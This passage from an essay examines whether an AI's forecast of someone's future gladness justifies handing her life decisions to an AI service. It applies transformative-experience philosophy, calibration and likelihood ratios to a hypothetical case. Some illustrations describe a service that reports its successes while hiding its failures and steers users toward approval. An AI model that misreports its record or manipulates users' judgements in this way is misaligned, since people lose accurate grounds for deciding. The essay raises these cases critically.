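# AI forecasts of your future preferences as evidence for delegating your decisions to AI

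## The choice to delegate and the forecast offered with it

A preference forecast is a prediction of what a person will want, approve of or choose at a later time. Streaming services make modest ones when they rank films for a subscriber. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) discusses a more serious proposal from bioethics, a program that would use an incapacitated patient's emails and posts to predict which treatment the patient would want. A company selling an AI system could also offer to have it run a customer's life and predict that she will be glad she let it take over.

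Mara, a hypothetical person, has received such an offer. She is forty-one, lives near her sister and left a hospital job some years ago to work for herself. The service would decide how she spends and invests, what work she takes, what medical care she has and where she lives. She could switch it off on any day. If she accepts, she will have a delegated life, one in which an AI system makes most of a person's important decisions for them. The offer comes with a forecast that there is a 92 per cent chance she will be glad in five years that she accepted.

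### Why delegating may be a transformative choice

Mara could try to decide in the standard way, by comparing expected values, which Villiger (2024) explains in the review article *Transformative Experience*. For each option, she would assign a value and a probability to every possible outcome, multiply the two and add up the products. She would then choose the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, also titled *Transformative Experience*, gives the example of a $100 bet on a football team that has an even chance of winning, with $105 in winnings if it does. The bet's expected value is 0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × (−100) = $2.50 and that of declining is $0, so someone who goes by expected value should bet.

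The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that some of life's largest decisions do not fit this procedure. A choice is transformative if its outcome teaches you something you could learn only by living it and also changes what you value. Having a first child is the usual example. Crockett (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Transformative Experience*, adds going to war, moving to a new country and facing a serious illness. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, calls the first change epistemic and the second personal, and each raises a different problem.

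Paul's example of a purely epistemic change is breakfast in Thailand. You know you like pineapple, but you have never tasted durian. You want to order whichever tastes better to you, but you can't, because you have no value to assign to the durian. Other people's descriptions (some call it the king of fruits, others compare it to a dead rat) don't supply one. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) describes a hole in the decision model where the value of the experience would normally go.

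Mara's forecast gives her a probability, but it does not obviously give her the value she lacks. Suppose being glad in five years is worth 10 to her and being sorry is worth −10. With a 92 per cent chance of being glad, delegating has an expected value of 0.92 × 10 + 0.08 × (−10) = 8.4. But if the gladness is mild and the regret dreadful, worth 1 and −20, the same 92 per cent chance gives an expected value of 0.92 × 1 + 0.08 × (−20) = −0.68, and she should decline if carrying on as she is counts as zero.

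A personal change creates a different problem, which remains even if Mara somehow learns all the values. Suppose that today she would give the delegated life 3 out of 10 and her present life 7, and that after five years of delegation she would give them 8 and 4. She can calculate with either pair of numbers, but the first favours carrying on and the second favours delegating. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, would combine the values of earlier and later selves in a weighted total. If the later Mara gets weight *w* and the present one gets 1 − *w*, delegating scores 3 + 5*w* and carrying on scores 7 − 3*w*, so she should delegate when *w* is above one half. But Villiger points out that decision theory does not determine what *w* should be. Paul has also objected that Pettigrew's method assumes we can meaningfully compare the preferences of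 the two selves.

Whether delegating is transformative in this way depends on the person's past experience. In the case of parenthood, some philosophers reply that helping to bring up a much younger sibling gives you at least some evidence of what being a parent is like. Paul answers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, that parenthood may simply not be transformative for someone with enough experience of that sort. Similarly, a former monk might know quite well what it is like to live under someone else's decisions. Mara already uses an accountant and mostly does what her doctor advises, but she has never gone a year without making up her own mind about something large. She probably can't work out from her experience with the accountant what five such years would be like.

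The case for a personal change is easier to make. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires*, imagines someone who is content to be a bit lazy, likes challenging authority, and is considering joining the Army Reserves. She can see that the army would make her tough and respectful of authority, and that she would then value these traits. Mara might likewise come to prize a quiet mind and stop caring about the independence for which she gave up the hospital job. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that repeated use of AI assistants can influence what their users value. It cites earlier work for this and does not measure the effect, so it gives us reason to think Mara's values could change but no estimate of how much.

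Even if Mara can switch the service off whenever she likes, Paul could argue that trying it is not like trying durian, since she allows that a choice can seem reversible when its effect on the person is not. Switching off would give Mara her decisions back, but not the values she had before. The service will also have already changed her by the time she decides whether to switch it off.

The forecast also doesn't cover how Mara comes to delegate her decisions. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting for a new life, which means confronting the change and taking it up as one's own, and drifting into it through inertia. If Mara starts a free trial and never gets round to ending it, she has drifted, though she may be very happy with the result. Ji argues that a good outcome doesn't show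 that the person really chose, since people can drift into lives that turn out well and opt for lives that turn out badly. Ji also worries that a probability can make such a future look more settled than it is.

### What the vampires advise

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. A painless bite would give you immortality, new senses and great strength. You would have to avoid sunlight and drink blood, though modern vampires drink the blood of cows and chickens. All your friends have already become vampires. They love it, would never go back, and cannot explain why to a human.

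You can't assign a value to life as a vampire, but people who have become vampires apparently can. Their interests and views were much like yours before the bite, so they are about as relevant as any witnesses you could hope to find. Their testimony, which is what they tell you, taken as a reason to believe it, therefore seems to supply the value you can't assign yourself.

Paul distrusts the vampires' testimony because they are no longer human, and so "their preferences are the ones vampires have". In the *Précis* she adds that vampires have a reputation for manipulation, and that the bite itself may have twisted their desires. These are separate worries. A scrupulously honest vampire might have twisted desires without knowing it. Even an honest vampire with untwisted desires still judges the life by what vampires care about, when you wanted to know whether to become someone who cares about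 those things. Paul concludes only that testimony is incomplete, not that it is worthless. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa's *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) and Bloom's *Arguing with the Vampire* (2019) give it a larger role, while Villiger argues that AI cannot supply what is missing.

In Mara's case, the service's existing customers take the place of the vampires. If the company reached its 92 per cent figure by asking customers five years in whether they were glad, the figure measures the same kind of enthusiasm the vampires expressed and has whatever flaws that enthusiasm had as evidence.

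### Four things the forecast might predict

The company could mean several things by "glad". It might be predicting that Mara will still have the service on in five years. It might be predicting her later approval, meaning that after living with the delegation she will say she is glad of it. It might mean that she will be better off by some measure, such as savings or health, than she would have been without the service. Or it might mean that she will approve in her unshaped judgement, meaning that she would favour the delegated life even if the system had not steered her towards approving of it. Any one of these can be true while the other three are false.

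Suppose Mara keeps the service on because she is out of practice at making decisions and all her accounts now run through it. She says she regrets starting, and her low opinion of the arrangement is not the result of steering. Her savings and health are worse than they would have been without it. Only the prediction that she would keep the service on has come true.

Later approval can also occur without benefit or continued use. Harman describes a drug that leads you to make choices that seriously harm you, but leaves you happy with those choices and glad you took it. A service could work a little like the drug if it sent Mara a monthly account of its successes and left out its failures. Suppose her finances suffer, and she switches the service off in the fifth year because the fee has gone up. She still says she is glad she used it, though she would have regretted it if she had seen the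 failures.

Suppose instead that the measures come out well. Mara has more money and lower blood pressure than she would have had without the service, but she switched it off in the third year and tells anyone who asks that she regrets using it. Her judgement would be no more favourable if the service had not shaped it. She minds having had a good life picked out for her, and that matters more to her than the money.

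In the remaining case, the service moves Mara to the town where her father is dying and cuts her working hours, and she loses income and a good deal of sleep as a result. Left to judge for herself, she would have thought this exactly right. But the service annoys her by repeatedly prompting her to appreciate what it has done, and she switches it off and says she wishes she had never started. Her behaviour, her words and her bank balance all count against the delegated life, even though her unshaped judgement favours it.

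A company will find some of these much easier to predict than others. It has records of whether customers keep a service on. Villiger observes that the success of Netflix's algorithm depends on whether we choose and watch the film it suggests, not on whether it predicts how much we value the film. Asking people how much they value something is harder. Villiger notes that verbal ratings from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked" may not be evenly spaced, that different people may understand the words differently, and that how likeable an outcome is makes up only part of its value.

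Harman uses "being glad" of something to mean preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, rather than feeling happy. In some of her cases, a person can predict that she will be glad whichever way she chooses. A fourteen-year-old girl who has a baby will love the child and will not wish she had waited, but if she does wait, she will be glad of that. "I'll be glad I did it" would then support both choices, which cannot be right. So Mara should also ask the company for the chance that in five years she would be glad to have declined. If that is also 92 per cent, the forecast does very little to help her choose.

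Of the four, unshaped judgement seems closest to what Mara wants to know. She is asking whether the life would be good by her own standards, and the other three can all be true without answering that question. Her unshaped judgement is the one she would make after living the five years and learning from them, perhaps with changed values, but without having been steered.

### Odds, calibration and scores

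How far should a message like the company's move her? The useful quantity is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The rule for updating is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose Mara starts with even odds that she would approve in her unshaped judgement, and that the company shows a forecast this favourable to 90 of every 100 people who would approve and 60 of every 100 who would not. The likelihood ratio is 90/60 = 1.5, so her odds become 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 per cent.

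That is a long way from 92. If the company showed the message to only 10 of every 100 people who would not approve, the ratio would be 9 and she should raise her estimate to 90 per cent. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the company also shows the favourable message to people whom the delegated life would not suit, and she cannot learn that from the figure in the message.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted things happen. If the company gives 1,000 people a 92 per cent chance of being glad and 920 of them are, those forecasts are well calibrated. If only 700 are, the company is overconfident.

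A forecast that is well calibrated overall can still fit Mara poorly. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss in which half of all people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who is going to decline one, or who hasn't decided, does not know that her own chance is 50 per cent. Suppose, similarly, that 100 of the company's 1,000 customers had, like Mara, given up a secure job for the sake of independence, and that 60 of them were glad, as were 860 of the other 900. The total is still 920, so the company's 92 per cent remains calibrated for its customers as a whole, but 60 per cent would be the better figure for her.

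The Brier score takes this into account. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the predicted thing happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.92 scores (1 − 0.92)² = 0.0064 if Mara is glad and (0 − 0.92)² = 0.8464 if she is not. Telling all 1,000 customers 92 per cent gives an average score of about 0.074. Telling the 100 independent ones 60 per cent and the rest 95.6 per cent lowers the average to about 0.062, because the forecasts now distinguish between customers with different chances of being glad.

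The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that you get the best expected score, which here is the lowest, by stating your real probability. If your real probability is *q* and you state *p*, your expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term doesn't depend on what you state, and the second is zero only when *p* = *q*. If you believe the probability is 70 per cent, for example, your expected score is 0.21 if you state 70 per cent and about 0.26 if you state 92.

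This holds only if the forecast does not affect the outcome. A self-fulfilling forecast comes true, or becomes more likely to, because someone made it or acted on it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), a set of experiments with 1,305 participants, found that AI predictions can change how people reason when they make a decision.

A forecast also can't be scored unless somebody records how it turned out. The company can check whether Mara still has the service on, ask her whether she is glad, and compare her savings with those of similar people who declined. None of these records contains her unshaped judgement, which is what she would have concluded without the steering. A company that has steered its customers can therefore have an excellent Brier score for predicting their later approval without being scored on their unshaped judgement, which is what Mara wanted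 to know about.

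## Whether a forecast can stand in for testimony

Paul doubts the vampires' testimony partly because she infers that if you don't know what an experience is like, you can't say what it would be worth to you. Dougherty and colleagues think this inference fails. In their example, a prisoner called Mary prefers the taste of sugar to salt, while her guard prefers salt. The same taste can therefore be worth more to one person than to another, so what an experience is like differs from what it is worth to someone. Mary might find out what something is worth to her without finding out what it is like. Most people, for example, don't know what a year of solitary confinement is like but know they would hate it.

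Their main example is a funfair attraction called the Mystery Closet, where customers have an experience that almost nobody has had before. Thousands have tried it, all of them say they greatly valued it, and entry is free. Mary can't know what happens inside, but she should obviously go in. Testimony still helps when the witnesses disagree. If half of the people who try durian quite like it and the other half find it slightly nauseating, Mary should give herself an even chance of liking it. Whether she eats it depends on how she feels about risk.

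People also learn from behaviour and from comparison. Anyone watching a dog race along a beach can tell that it is having a good time, without knowing what it is like to be a dog. A childless nursery teacher who loves being around children has some grounds for thinking he would value being a parent.

A forecasting system could draw on all of this by reading what customers write, logging what they do, and comparing Mara's past with theirs. If Dougherty and colleagues are right, it doesn't matter that the system has never lived any life, delegated or not. Mary only needed evidence about how much she would value the experience of the closet, so nobody had to convey the experience itself to her.

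Dougherty and colleagues report that Paul agreed, in correspondence, that Mary can rationally trust what people say about the closet and about the evenly divided durian. Her difficulty is with choices where people vary widely in how much they value the outcome. Dougherty and colleagues reply that such evidence is hard to use whether or not the outcome is transformative. They borrow a case from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is very hard to say how confident you should be that the next object will be toothpaste, though toothpaste isn't transformative. Some philosophers would give a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Mara's evidence may be like this too. If the records support only a range from 60 to 95 per cent and a company tells her 92, she shouldn't rely on the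 precision of that figure.

By Dougherty and colleagues' argument, Mara can use a forecast to estimate what the delegated life would be worth to her. They do not claim to have solved the problem of changing values, and they leave open how much her later values should count.

Paul also objects on grounds of authenticity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that in personally significant choices the person must assign the values herself. One of her examples is Anne, who has always thought that a child would make her miserable but has one because she knows it will maximise her utility. Paul finds this bizarre. Dougherty and colleagues think Anne has simply changed her mind after looking at the evidence. They suspect that Paul has confused imagining an outcome for yourself with aiming to satisfy your own preferences. Only the second seems to have much to do with authenticity,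 and Anne can do it while relying on a survey.

*Uncomfortable Decisions* (Bloom and Paul, 2022) takes up the same disagreement in a story that involves an AI. A professor with a tempting job offer hires a benevolent AI, which works out which jobs people like her have enjoyed most, "scales these results (somehow)" and picks the best one. She will probably say afterwards that it made her happier than the alternatives would have. Bloom thinks people would be comfortable relying on such a system as long as they made the final choice. Paul doubts it, because the professor has not imagined the lives she is choosing between. Mara can meet Bloom's condition when she decides whether to delegate, since she can read the forecast and then make up her own mind. But Bloom and Paul agree that people are happier making significant decisions themselves, and Mara would make very few of those if she delegated.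 Even on Bloom's view, then, Mara could reasonably consult the forecast and still have a reason not to delegate.

### A witness and a forecaster

A customer who has delegated his decisions for five years can tell Mara what that life has been worth to him, but like the vampires, he judges it by the values he acquired by living it. The forecasting system has not lived that life or been changed by it, but if it learned from such customers which people end up glad, its forecasts have the same flaws as their enthusiastic reports.

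A forecaster can still have evidence that a witness lacks. Crockett raises the possibility that transformative experiences bring losses of knowledge as well as gains, so that people lose access to what their experiences were like before. If that happens under delegation, a customer who says he prefers his new life is comparing it with an old one he no longer remembers properly. A system that kept his diary from the year before he joined would not depend on his memory. It could also count the people who left, whom Mara would miss by talking only to current customers. Suppose 1,000 people joined and 600 are still customers, of whom 552, or 92 per cent, are glad they joined. If only 100 of the 400 who left are glad they tried it, the figure for everyone who joined is about 65 per cent.

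She can ask a witness what he gave up, whether he misses arguing with his bank, and what he cared about before he joined. She might discover that he always hated making decisions, in which case his gladness is weak evidence that she would be glad too. A chatbot could produce answers to the same questions, but it has no life of its own to report on.

### Testimony or an instrument reading

Mara's sister gives her word when she tells Mara that she will be glad. Mara can ask her sister how she knows, and can blame her if she turns out to have been careless or had something to gain. When a bathroom scale shows 70 kilograms, nobody gives their word. Mara believes the reading because scales like it have been accurate in the past, and if it turns out to be broken, she throws it away without feeling betrayed.

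Villiger follows several authors who hold that language models produce text and not reasons, because they do not think. On this view, a chatbot's forecast differs from her sister's assurance, though it may look similar, especially if it is in the first person. Villiger applies the view to choices where neither option is better and the two are not equally good, such as whether to become a physician or a philosopher. He thinks that picking one merely because a model recommended it would mean acting on no reason, although a person may find a reason in the model's text and adopt it as her own.

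A system that can't vouch for anything can still provide evidence if its outputs correlate with the facts. A thermometer doesn't think, but a low reading is an excellent reason to put on a coat because thermometers are reliable. Mara can likewise treat the forecast as evidence if the system has a good track record, whereas she might accept her sister's word simply because she knows her sister.

The system's track record also has to cover the kind of question Mara is asking. Success at predicting which films people will finish does not show that a system can predict how they will feel about having delegated their decisions to AI. A forecast should also stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, discuss the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin's worry that the politeness or word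 choice of a prompt can substantially change a language model's output. They expect better prompting methods to help and point out that people are sensitive to framing too. Mara could check this by asking the same question in different tones. If the figure is 92 per cent when she asks politely and 74 per cent when she is curt, at least one of those figures is a poor guide to her future.

The company could still testify. If it tells Mara that its forecasts are right as often as their stated confidence implies, it is making an ordinary assertion through people who can answer for it. But that assertion is about the forecasting system rather than her future preferences, and the people making it want her to subscribe. If the company states in its terms of service that the forecast is for information only and disclaims responsibility for it, then it has declined to give its word, and Mara has only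 the track record to go on.

### What the data would have to contain

Villiger concludes that AI cannot make a transformative choice rational, even under assumptions that favor the AI. He sets aside bias and assumes that the system draws correct conclusions whenever the relevant data are available, and that users can judge roughly how accurate those conclusions are. If Villiger is right, the company's system could not make such a choice rational even if it satisfied all these assumptions, and it may satisfy none of them.

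His first objection is that the relevant data don't exist. Courts use AI to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, which is possible because records show which past prisoners did. The output is a probability, which is easy to interpret. To predict what the delegated life would be worth to Mara, a system would need records of what it was worth to other people, in numbers she could interpret.

Utilities, the numbers that decision theory uses for value, have no fixed zero or unit, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If *u* represents someone's preferences, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. If Mara knows only that a customer got 80 from delegating, she therefore can't tell how good or bad that is. Following the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, Villiger argues that she would need at least two anchors, values on her own scale that she could match with values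 on the customer's.

Imagine she somehow knew that a quiet Sunday was worth exactly as much to her as to him, and so was a fortnight by the sea. He scores them 20 and 60, and she scores them 0 and 10. She could then convert any of his scores into hers with

her score = 0.25 × his score − 5,

and his 80 for delegation would be 15 for her. But nothing tells her that a Sunday matters exactly as much to her as to him. Villiger thinks that anchors of this kind do not seem to exist.

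Mara can avoid part of this problem by having the system predict only which life she would prefer. A customer who scores delegation at 80 and his old life at 50 prefers delegation, and changing the zero point or unit of his scale doesn't alter that. So the system could record only which life each customer prefers, and it would never have to match two people's scales. But it would no longer predict how glad or sorry Mara would be, and her expected value depends on that.

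Another way to avoid asking about value is to infer preferences from what people choose. Villiger thinks this is pointless for transformative choices, because people making them don't know which option is best. If 10,000 people have signed up for the service, this shows only that they expected it to suit them or liked the advertisement. The objection is weaker for choices people make afterwards. A customer who turns the service back on after a month without it knows much more about what he is choosing. But he makes that choice with the values he has now, which brings back the problem with the vampires.

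Villiger has two more worries about inferring preferences that also apply to Mara. The first is that predictions get harder as the options become less alike, because people have chosen between them less often. It is easier to predict which of two films someone prefers than whether she would rather watch a film or clean the bathroom, and Mara is choosing between whole ways of living. The second concerns options that are on a par, like the two careers. Someone who commits herself to tennis over football behaves just like someone who preferred tennis all along, so a system can't distinguish the two from behaviour. If Mara's two lives are on a par, a forecast that she prefers one would imply that the matter is already settled when it is still up to her.

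### Whose values the prediction uses

Villiger says that even if the data existed and the scales matched, Paul would still object that a person who decides by such a prediction is alienated from her decision in two ways. Epistemic alienation means that the values guiding the decision are those of the average member of the population the prediction is based on, rather than her own. Metaphysical alienation means that she is cut off from the person she might become.

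When a patient is incapacitated, relatives often have to guess what she would have wanted, and they often guess wrong. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would predict a patient's wishes from demographic facts and from surveys of what people say they would want in hypothetical situations. Critics replied that doctors don't respect a patient's autonomy by giving her whatever people of her age and background tend to choose. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues responded by proposing a Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own data, which they describe as something like a "digital psychological twin". Researchers have since built a similar prototype, with some early success.

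Villiger replies that personal data predict nothing on their own. Suppose a system has data on how many baby videos a woman watches, how many photographs she takes of her friends' children and what she writes about motherhood in her diary. It still needs a rule drawn from other people, such as "the more baby videos people watch, the more they will value parenthood", so her data only place her in a smaller group.

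The rule might instead come from her own life. She has never become a parent before, so it can't be as simple as predicting vanilla because she has chosen it over strawberry every time. It would have to be more abstract, perhaps that the more warmly she writes about an option, the more she turns out to value it. That rule is about her, but Villiger asks why it should hold for an outcome whose value she can't know in advance, since what she writes about it isn't based on knowing its value.

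So a system can predict how a person will value an outcome from how other people valued the same outcome, or from how she valued other things. In Mara's case, it could use how people who had given up secure jobs for independence felt after five years of delegation, or how Mara has felt about holidays and flats that she wrote about enthusiastically. Villiger asks what she should do if the two kinds of evidence support different predictions.

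If both methods have a track record, she can combine their evidence. Suppose she starts with even odds that she would approve in her unshaped judgement. The evidence from similar customers has a likelihood ratio of 3, which counts in favour, and the evidence from her own history has a ratio of ½, which counts against. If the two are independent given whether she would approve, she can multiply the ratios to get 1.5, which makes her probability 60 per cent. If the system used her writing to decide which customers were similar to her, the two may not be independent, and multiplying could count some of the evidence twice. But this is an ordinary statistical difficulty, and neither kind of evidence is worthless just because it leaves out what the other contains.

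The dilemma also seems to apply beyond transformative choices. A doctor who predicts that a vaccine will protect you relies on how it worked in other people's bodies. Bloom and Paul say that you shouldn't refuse it on the unsupported belief that your body is different, and that the same goes for preferences. They imagine Perverse Man, who would be miserable in the hotel everyone else calls a paradise and happy in the one everyone else calls disgusting, and point out that no such person exists. But some differences do matter. One of the two dislikes cheese, and the best-reviewed restaurant in town might specialise in it. The wider evidence is a poor guide for Mara only if she differs from the other customers in some way that affects how she would take to delegation. Villiger is right that the prediction doesn't consist of her own values, but it could still predict them well.

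The medical predictor gives Mara less support than its name suggests. It tries to predict the preferences a patient had when she was last able to decide, whereas the company claims to predict preferences that Mara doesn't have yet. Earp and colleagues accept that even a patient who recovers may be unable to confirm a prediction, because the illness may have changed her answer. They suggest testing the system on people who can still decide, by comparing its predictions with what those people say they would want in carefully described situations. This is a sensible test for a system meant for patients who can't express their preferences. But a system that passed it would predict what Mara would say today about living under delegation, which she can find out by asking herself.

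### Getting to know the later self

Metaphysical alienation would remain even if the system had Mara's own values exactly right. The Stanford Encyclopedia retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune. He thinks he may then lose his ideals, and he tells his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if he does. An accurate forecast that he will be a contented landowner would not cheer him up, because he denies that the landowner will be him.

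Bloom and Paul describe a similar problem with careers. An AI predicts that someone would be happier as a dentist, at +4, than as a pianist, at +2. Becoming a dentist would also make her care about what dentists care about and feel glad she never became a pianist. On Paul's view, she can't tell from the higher score whether dentistry would satisfy the preferences she has now or replace them. The company's 92 per cent has the same defect, because it could be accurate either because delegation gives people what they wanted or because it changes what they want.

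Villiger considers training a digital twin on a person's data, having it choose the transformative option and letting its values shift as the person's would. Mara might then get to know her later self in advance by chatting with a twin that had been delegating for five years. People can already chat with a simulated future self on the Future You platform, though its developers stress that it doesn't accurately predict anybody's future. Villiger thinks that accurate twins are a long way off and that they might not help anyway, because Mara would be talking to an imitation of her later self that had only simulated living that life. He sees no reason why this should work better than talking to a real person who used to be like her.

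This seems right for Mara, at least while the twin learns about delegation from the company's customers. The twin might have more information about her than a stranger would, and be available at any hour, but its information about delegation, the one subject she needs to learn about, would come from those customers.

### If the forecast is simply accurate

Villiger considers the reply that Mara shouldn't care where the prediction comes from as long as it is right. He argues that even if the predicted values were accurate, and the system also accurately predicted how her values would shift, she would still be alienated from her transformed self and would still have to decide how much weight to give her present and future preferences. Prediction can't settle that second question because it is about what she ought to do.

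The point about alienation seems the weaker of the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Paul thinks that we can't empathise with our distant future selves even if nothing dramatic has happened to them. Yet a thirty-year-old can sensibly pay into a pension for herself at eighty, even if she can't imagine that life from the inside. If being unable to imagine your later self made a choice irrational, very few long-term choices would be rational. Parfit's Russian has a stronger complaint, which is that he rejects what he will come to value, but that is a claim about how much weight his future values should get.

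Most forecasts will not be perfectly accurate anyway. They can only shift the odds, and it is worth asking whether evidence that does no more than this escapes Villiger's conclusion. Let *g* be how good it would be for Mara to delegate and be glad, and *r* how bad it would be to delegate and be sorry, with carrying on as she is at zero. If *p* is her probability of being glad, delegating has a positive expected value when *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*r*, or in other words when

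*p*/(1 − *p*) > *r*/*g*.

The left side is her odds of being glad. At 92 per cent, they are 11.5 to 1, so she should delegate unless regret would be at least 11.5 times as bad as gladness would be good. At 60 per cent, they are 1.5 to 1, so she should decline if regret would be at least 1.5 times as bad.

Mara can use this rule without knowing what the delegated life is worth. She only has to judge whether *r*/*g* is above or below a certain number, and the better the evidence, the less exact that judgement has to be. Villiger allows ordinary reasoners some approximation, uncertainty and ignorance, since otherwise nobody could meet the standard of rationality. A rough view of *r*/*g* seems to fall within what he allows.

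Villiger does have a reply. He reports in his 2024 review that he has defended Paul's claim that the unknown subjective value of an outcome, the value of actually living it, can always swamp the values we can assess. If the regret might be unlike anything Mara has known, she can't be sure that it is less than 11.5 times as bad as the gladness is good. But Dougherty and colleagues would say that she has evidence about this too. Former customers can tell her whether they were mildly annoyed or couldn't get out of bed, and she doesn't need their exact utilities to tell the difference. The reply works best where the witnesses are few or confused, and it would not give Mary a reason to stay out of the Mystery Closet.

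All of this takes the odds as given, and Villiger's assumption that the AI is unbiased matters a great deal to those odds. If the company shows the favourable figure to everyone, whether or not delegation would suit them, the likelihood ratio is 1 and Mara's odds should stay where they were. They would be 11.5 to 1 only if they had started near there.

The weight of her later self is a different matter. Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, sets out to reformulate decision theory so that it can meet Paul's challenges, and then turns to the philosophical questions that remain. Which weights to use is one that Mara can't avoid. Take the scores from before, where she now gives delegation 3 and her present life 7, and may come to give them 8 and 4. Let *p* now be the probability that her values change in this way, and assume that otherwise they stay as they are. If her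 later self gets weight *w*, delegation scores 3 + 5*pw* and carrying on scores 7 − 3*pw*. Delegation comes out ahead when

*w* > 1/(2*p*).

If the chance of the change is 60 per cent, Mara should delegate only if she gives her later self more than about 83 per cent of the weight. If the chance is 92 per cent, that threshold falls to about 54 per cent. A better forecast can therefore change the decision of someone who already gives her later self most of the weight. But even certainty would lower the threshold only to the earlier one half. If Mara thinks her present values should count for more than the values delegation would give her, on these numbers she should decline, however sure she is that she would be glad.

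## Checking how well preferences have been predicted

Mara's decision may depend on whether her chance of being glad is closer to 92 per cent or 60 per cent. She can't check the company's figure directly, but she can look at how well people and machines have predicted preferences before. She also needs a baseline for judging their accuracy, and she could start with what she can find out without the system.

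### What a forecast has to beat

Mara's imagination is a fairly weak baseline for judging an AI's forecasts of her preferences. *Why the brain talks to itself* (Gilbert and Wilson, 2009) explains that people predict their feelings by simulating an event and noticing how the simulation makes them feel, which leads to systematic errors. A common error is the impact bias, which Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe as overestimating how strong a feeling will be and how long it will last. People make this mistake even when they know what the event is likely to involve. They sometimes make the opposite mistake, as when shoppers who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week.

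One explanation is that people don't foresee how much they will adapt. Walsh and Ayton (2009) describe health research in which exercises that drew attention to adaptation reduced the bias. Mara might picture the first time the service turns down a job she wanted, and forget that by the fiftieth time she may hardly notice.

In an experiment published in *Science* in 2009, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested whether people predict their enjoyment of an event better from a stranger's report than by imagining it. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, 33 female undergraduates each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Beforehand, each woman predicted how much she would enjoy it, using either the man's profile and photograph or another woman's report of how much she had enjoyed her own date with him. Each woman then saw the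 other piece of information too, so they all had the same information when they met the men. The women who had used the stranger's report made errors about half as large as those who had used the profile and photograph. In a second experiment, 88 undergraduates predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them, and their predictions were again more accurate when they used a stranger's report.

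Discover's *In terms of enjoyment other people know you better than you do* reports that 84 per cent of the women still thought a profile would serve them better for a future date with a different man. Mara may likewise feel that a detailed description of the service tells her more than a customer's remark that he enjoys it, but she may be wrong.

But a stranger's report works because people tend to react alike, and Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) notes that it is a poor guide where reactions vary widely. Most women may agree about which men are pleasant company for five minutes, but it is much less clear that most people would agree about having an AI choose where they live. The experiment also doesn't help with the vampire problem, because a speed date is too short for anyone's values to change.

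Mara could also ask her sister. The best evidence on how well this works comes from relatives' guesses about what incapacitated patients would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, found that relatives and other representatives predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly 68 per cent of the time. Representatives did no better if the patient had chosen them or had talked to them about treatment beforehand, so knowing someone well seems to help less than one would hope.

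### The base-rate trap

The speed-dating result suggests that a system could make forecasts simply by counting how many earlier users ended up glad. If 90 of every 100 did, a system that tells everyone "you will be glad" would be right 90 per cent of the time, which sounds far better than the 68 per cent that relatives manage.

The system gives the favourable message to all 90 of the people who will be glad and to all 10 of those who won't. Its likelihood ratio is therefore

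(90/90) / (10/10) = 1.

As before, a message that everyone receives should not change Mara's odds. If she didn't know that 90 per cent of users end up glad, the figure is useful to her, and she should probably take it more seriously than what she imagines. But it describes users in general and gives her no information specific to her.

Suppose that another system makes some unfavourable predictions. Of the 90 people who will be glad, it gives 85 a favourable prediction and 5 an unfavourable one. Of the 10 who will be sorry, it gives 5 a favourable prediction and 5 an unfavourable one. It is right about 85 + 5 = 90 people, so it is as accurate as the system that gives everyone the same prediction. But its favourable predictions have a likelihood ratio of (85/90)/(5/10), or about 1.9, and its unfavourable ones have a ratio of (5/90)/(5/10), or about 0.11. If Mara starts at odds of 9 to 1, a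 favourable prediction raises them to 17 to 1, or about 94 per cent, and an unfavourable one lowers them to even.

Someone with a 50 per cent chance of regret should think much harder about signing up than someone with a 6 per cent chance. The Brier score shows that this system can distinguish between them, but the accuracy figure doesn't. Giving everyone a 90 per cent chance of no regret scores 0.09, while giving 94 per cent to people who get the favourable message and 50 per cent to the rest scores about 0.072, which is better. When a company advertises its accuracy, Mara should ask how accurate it would have been if it had told everyone the same thing.

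### Simulated people and digital twins

In medicine, AI seems to predict patients' preferences about as well as relatives do. Earp and colleagues have not yet completed their own personalised predictor, but they report that a similar prototype built by two of their critics, Starke and Jox, reached a mean accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent. Its developers consider this at least as good as typical estimates of human surrogates' accuracy. It is hard to tell how much the prototype had learned about individual patients without knowing how accurate it would have been to predict the most common treatment choice for everyone.

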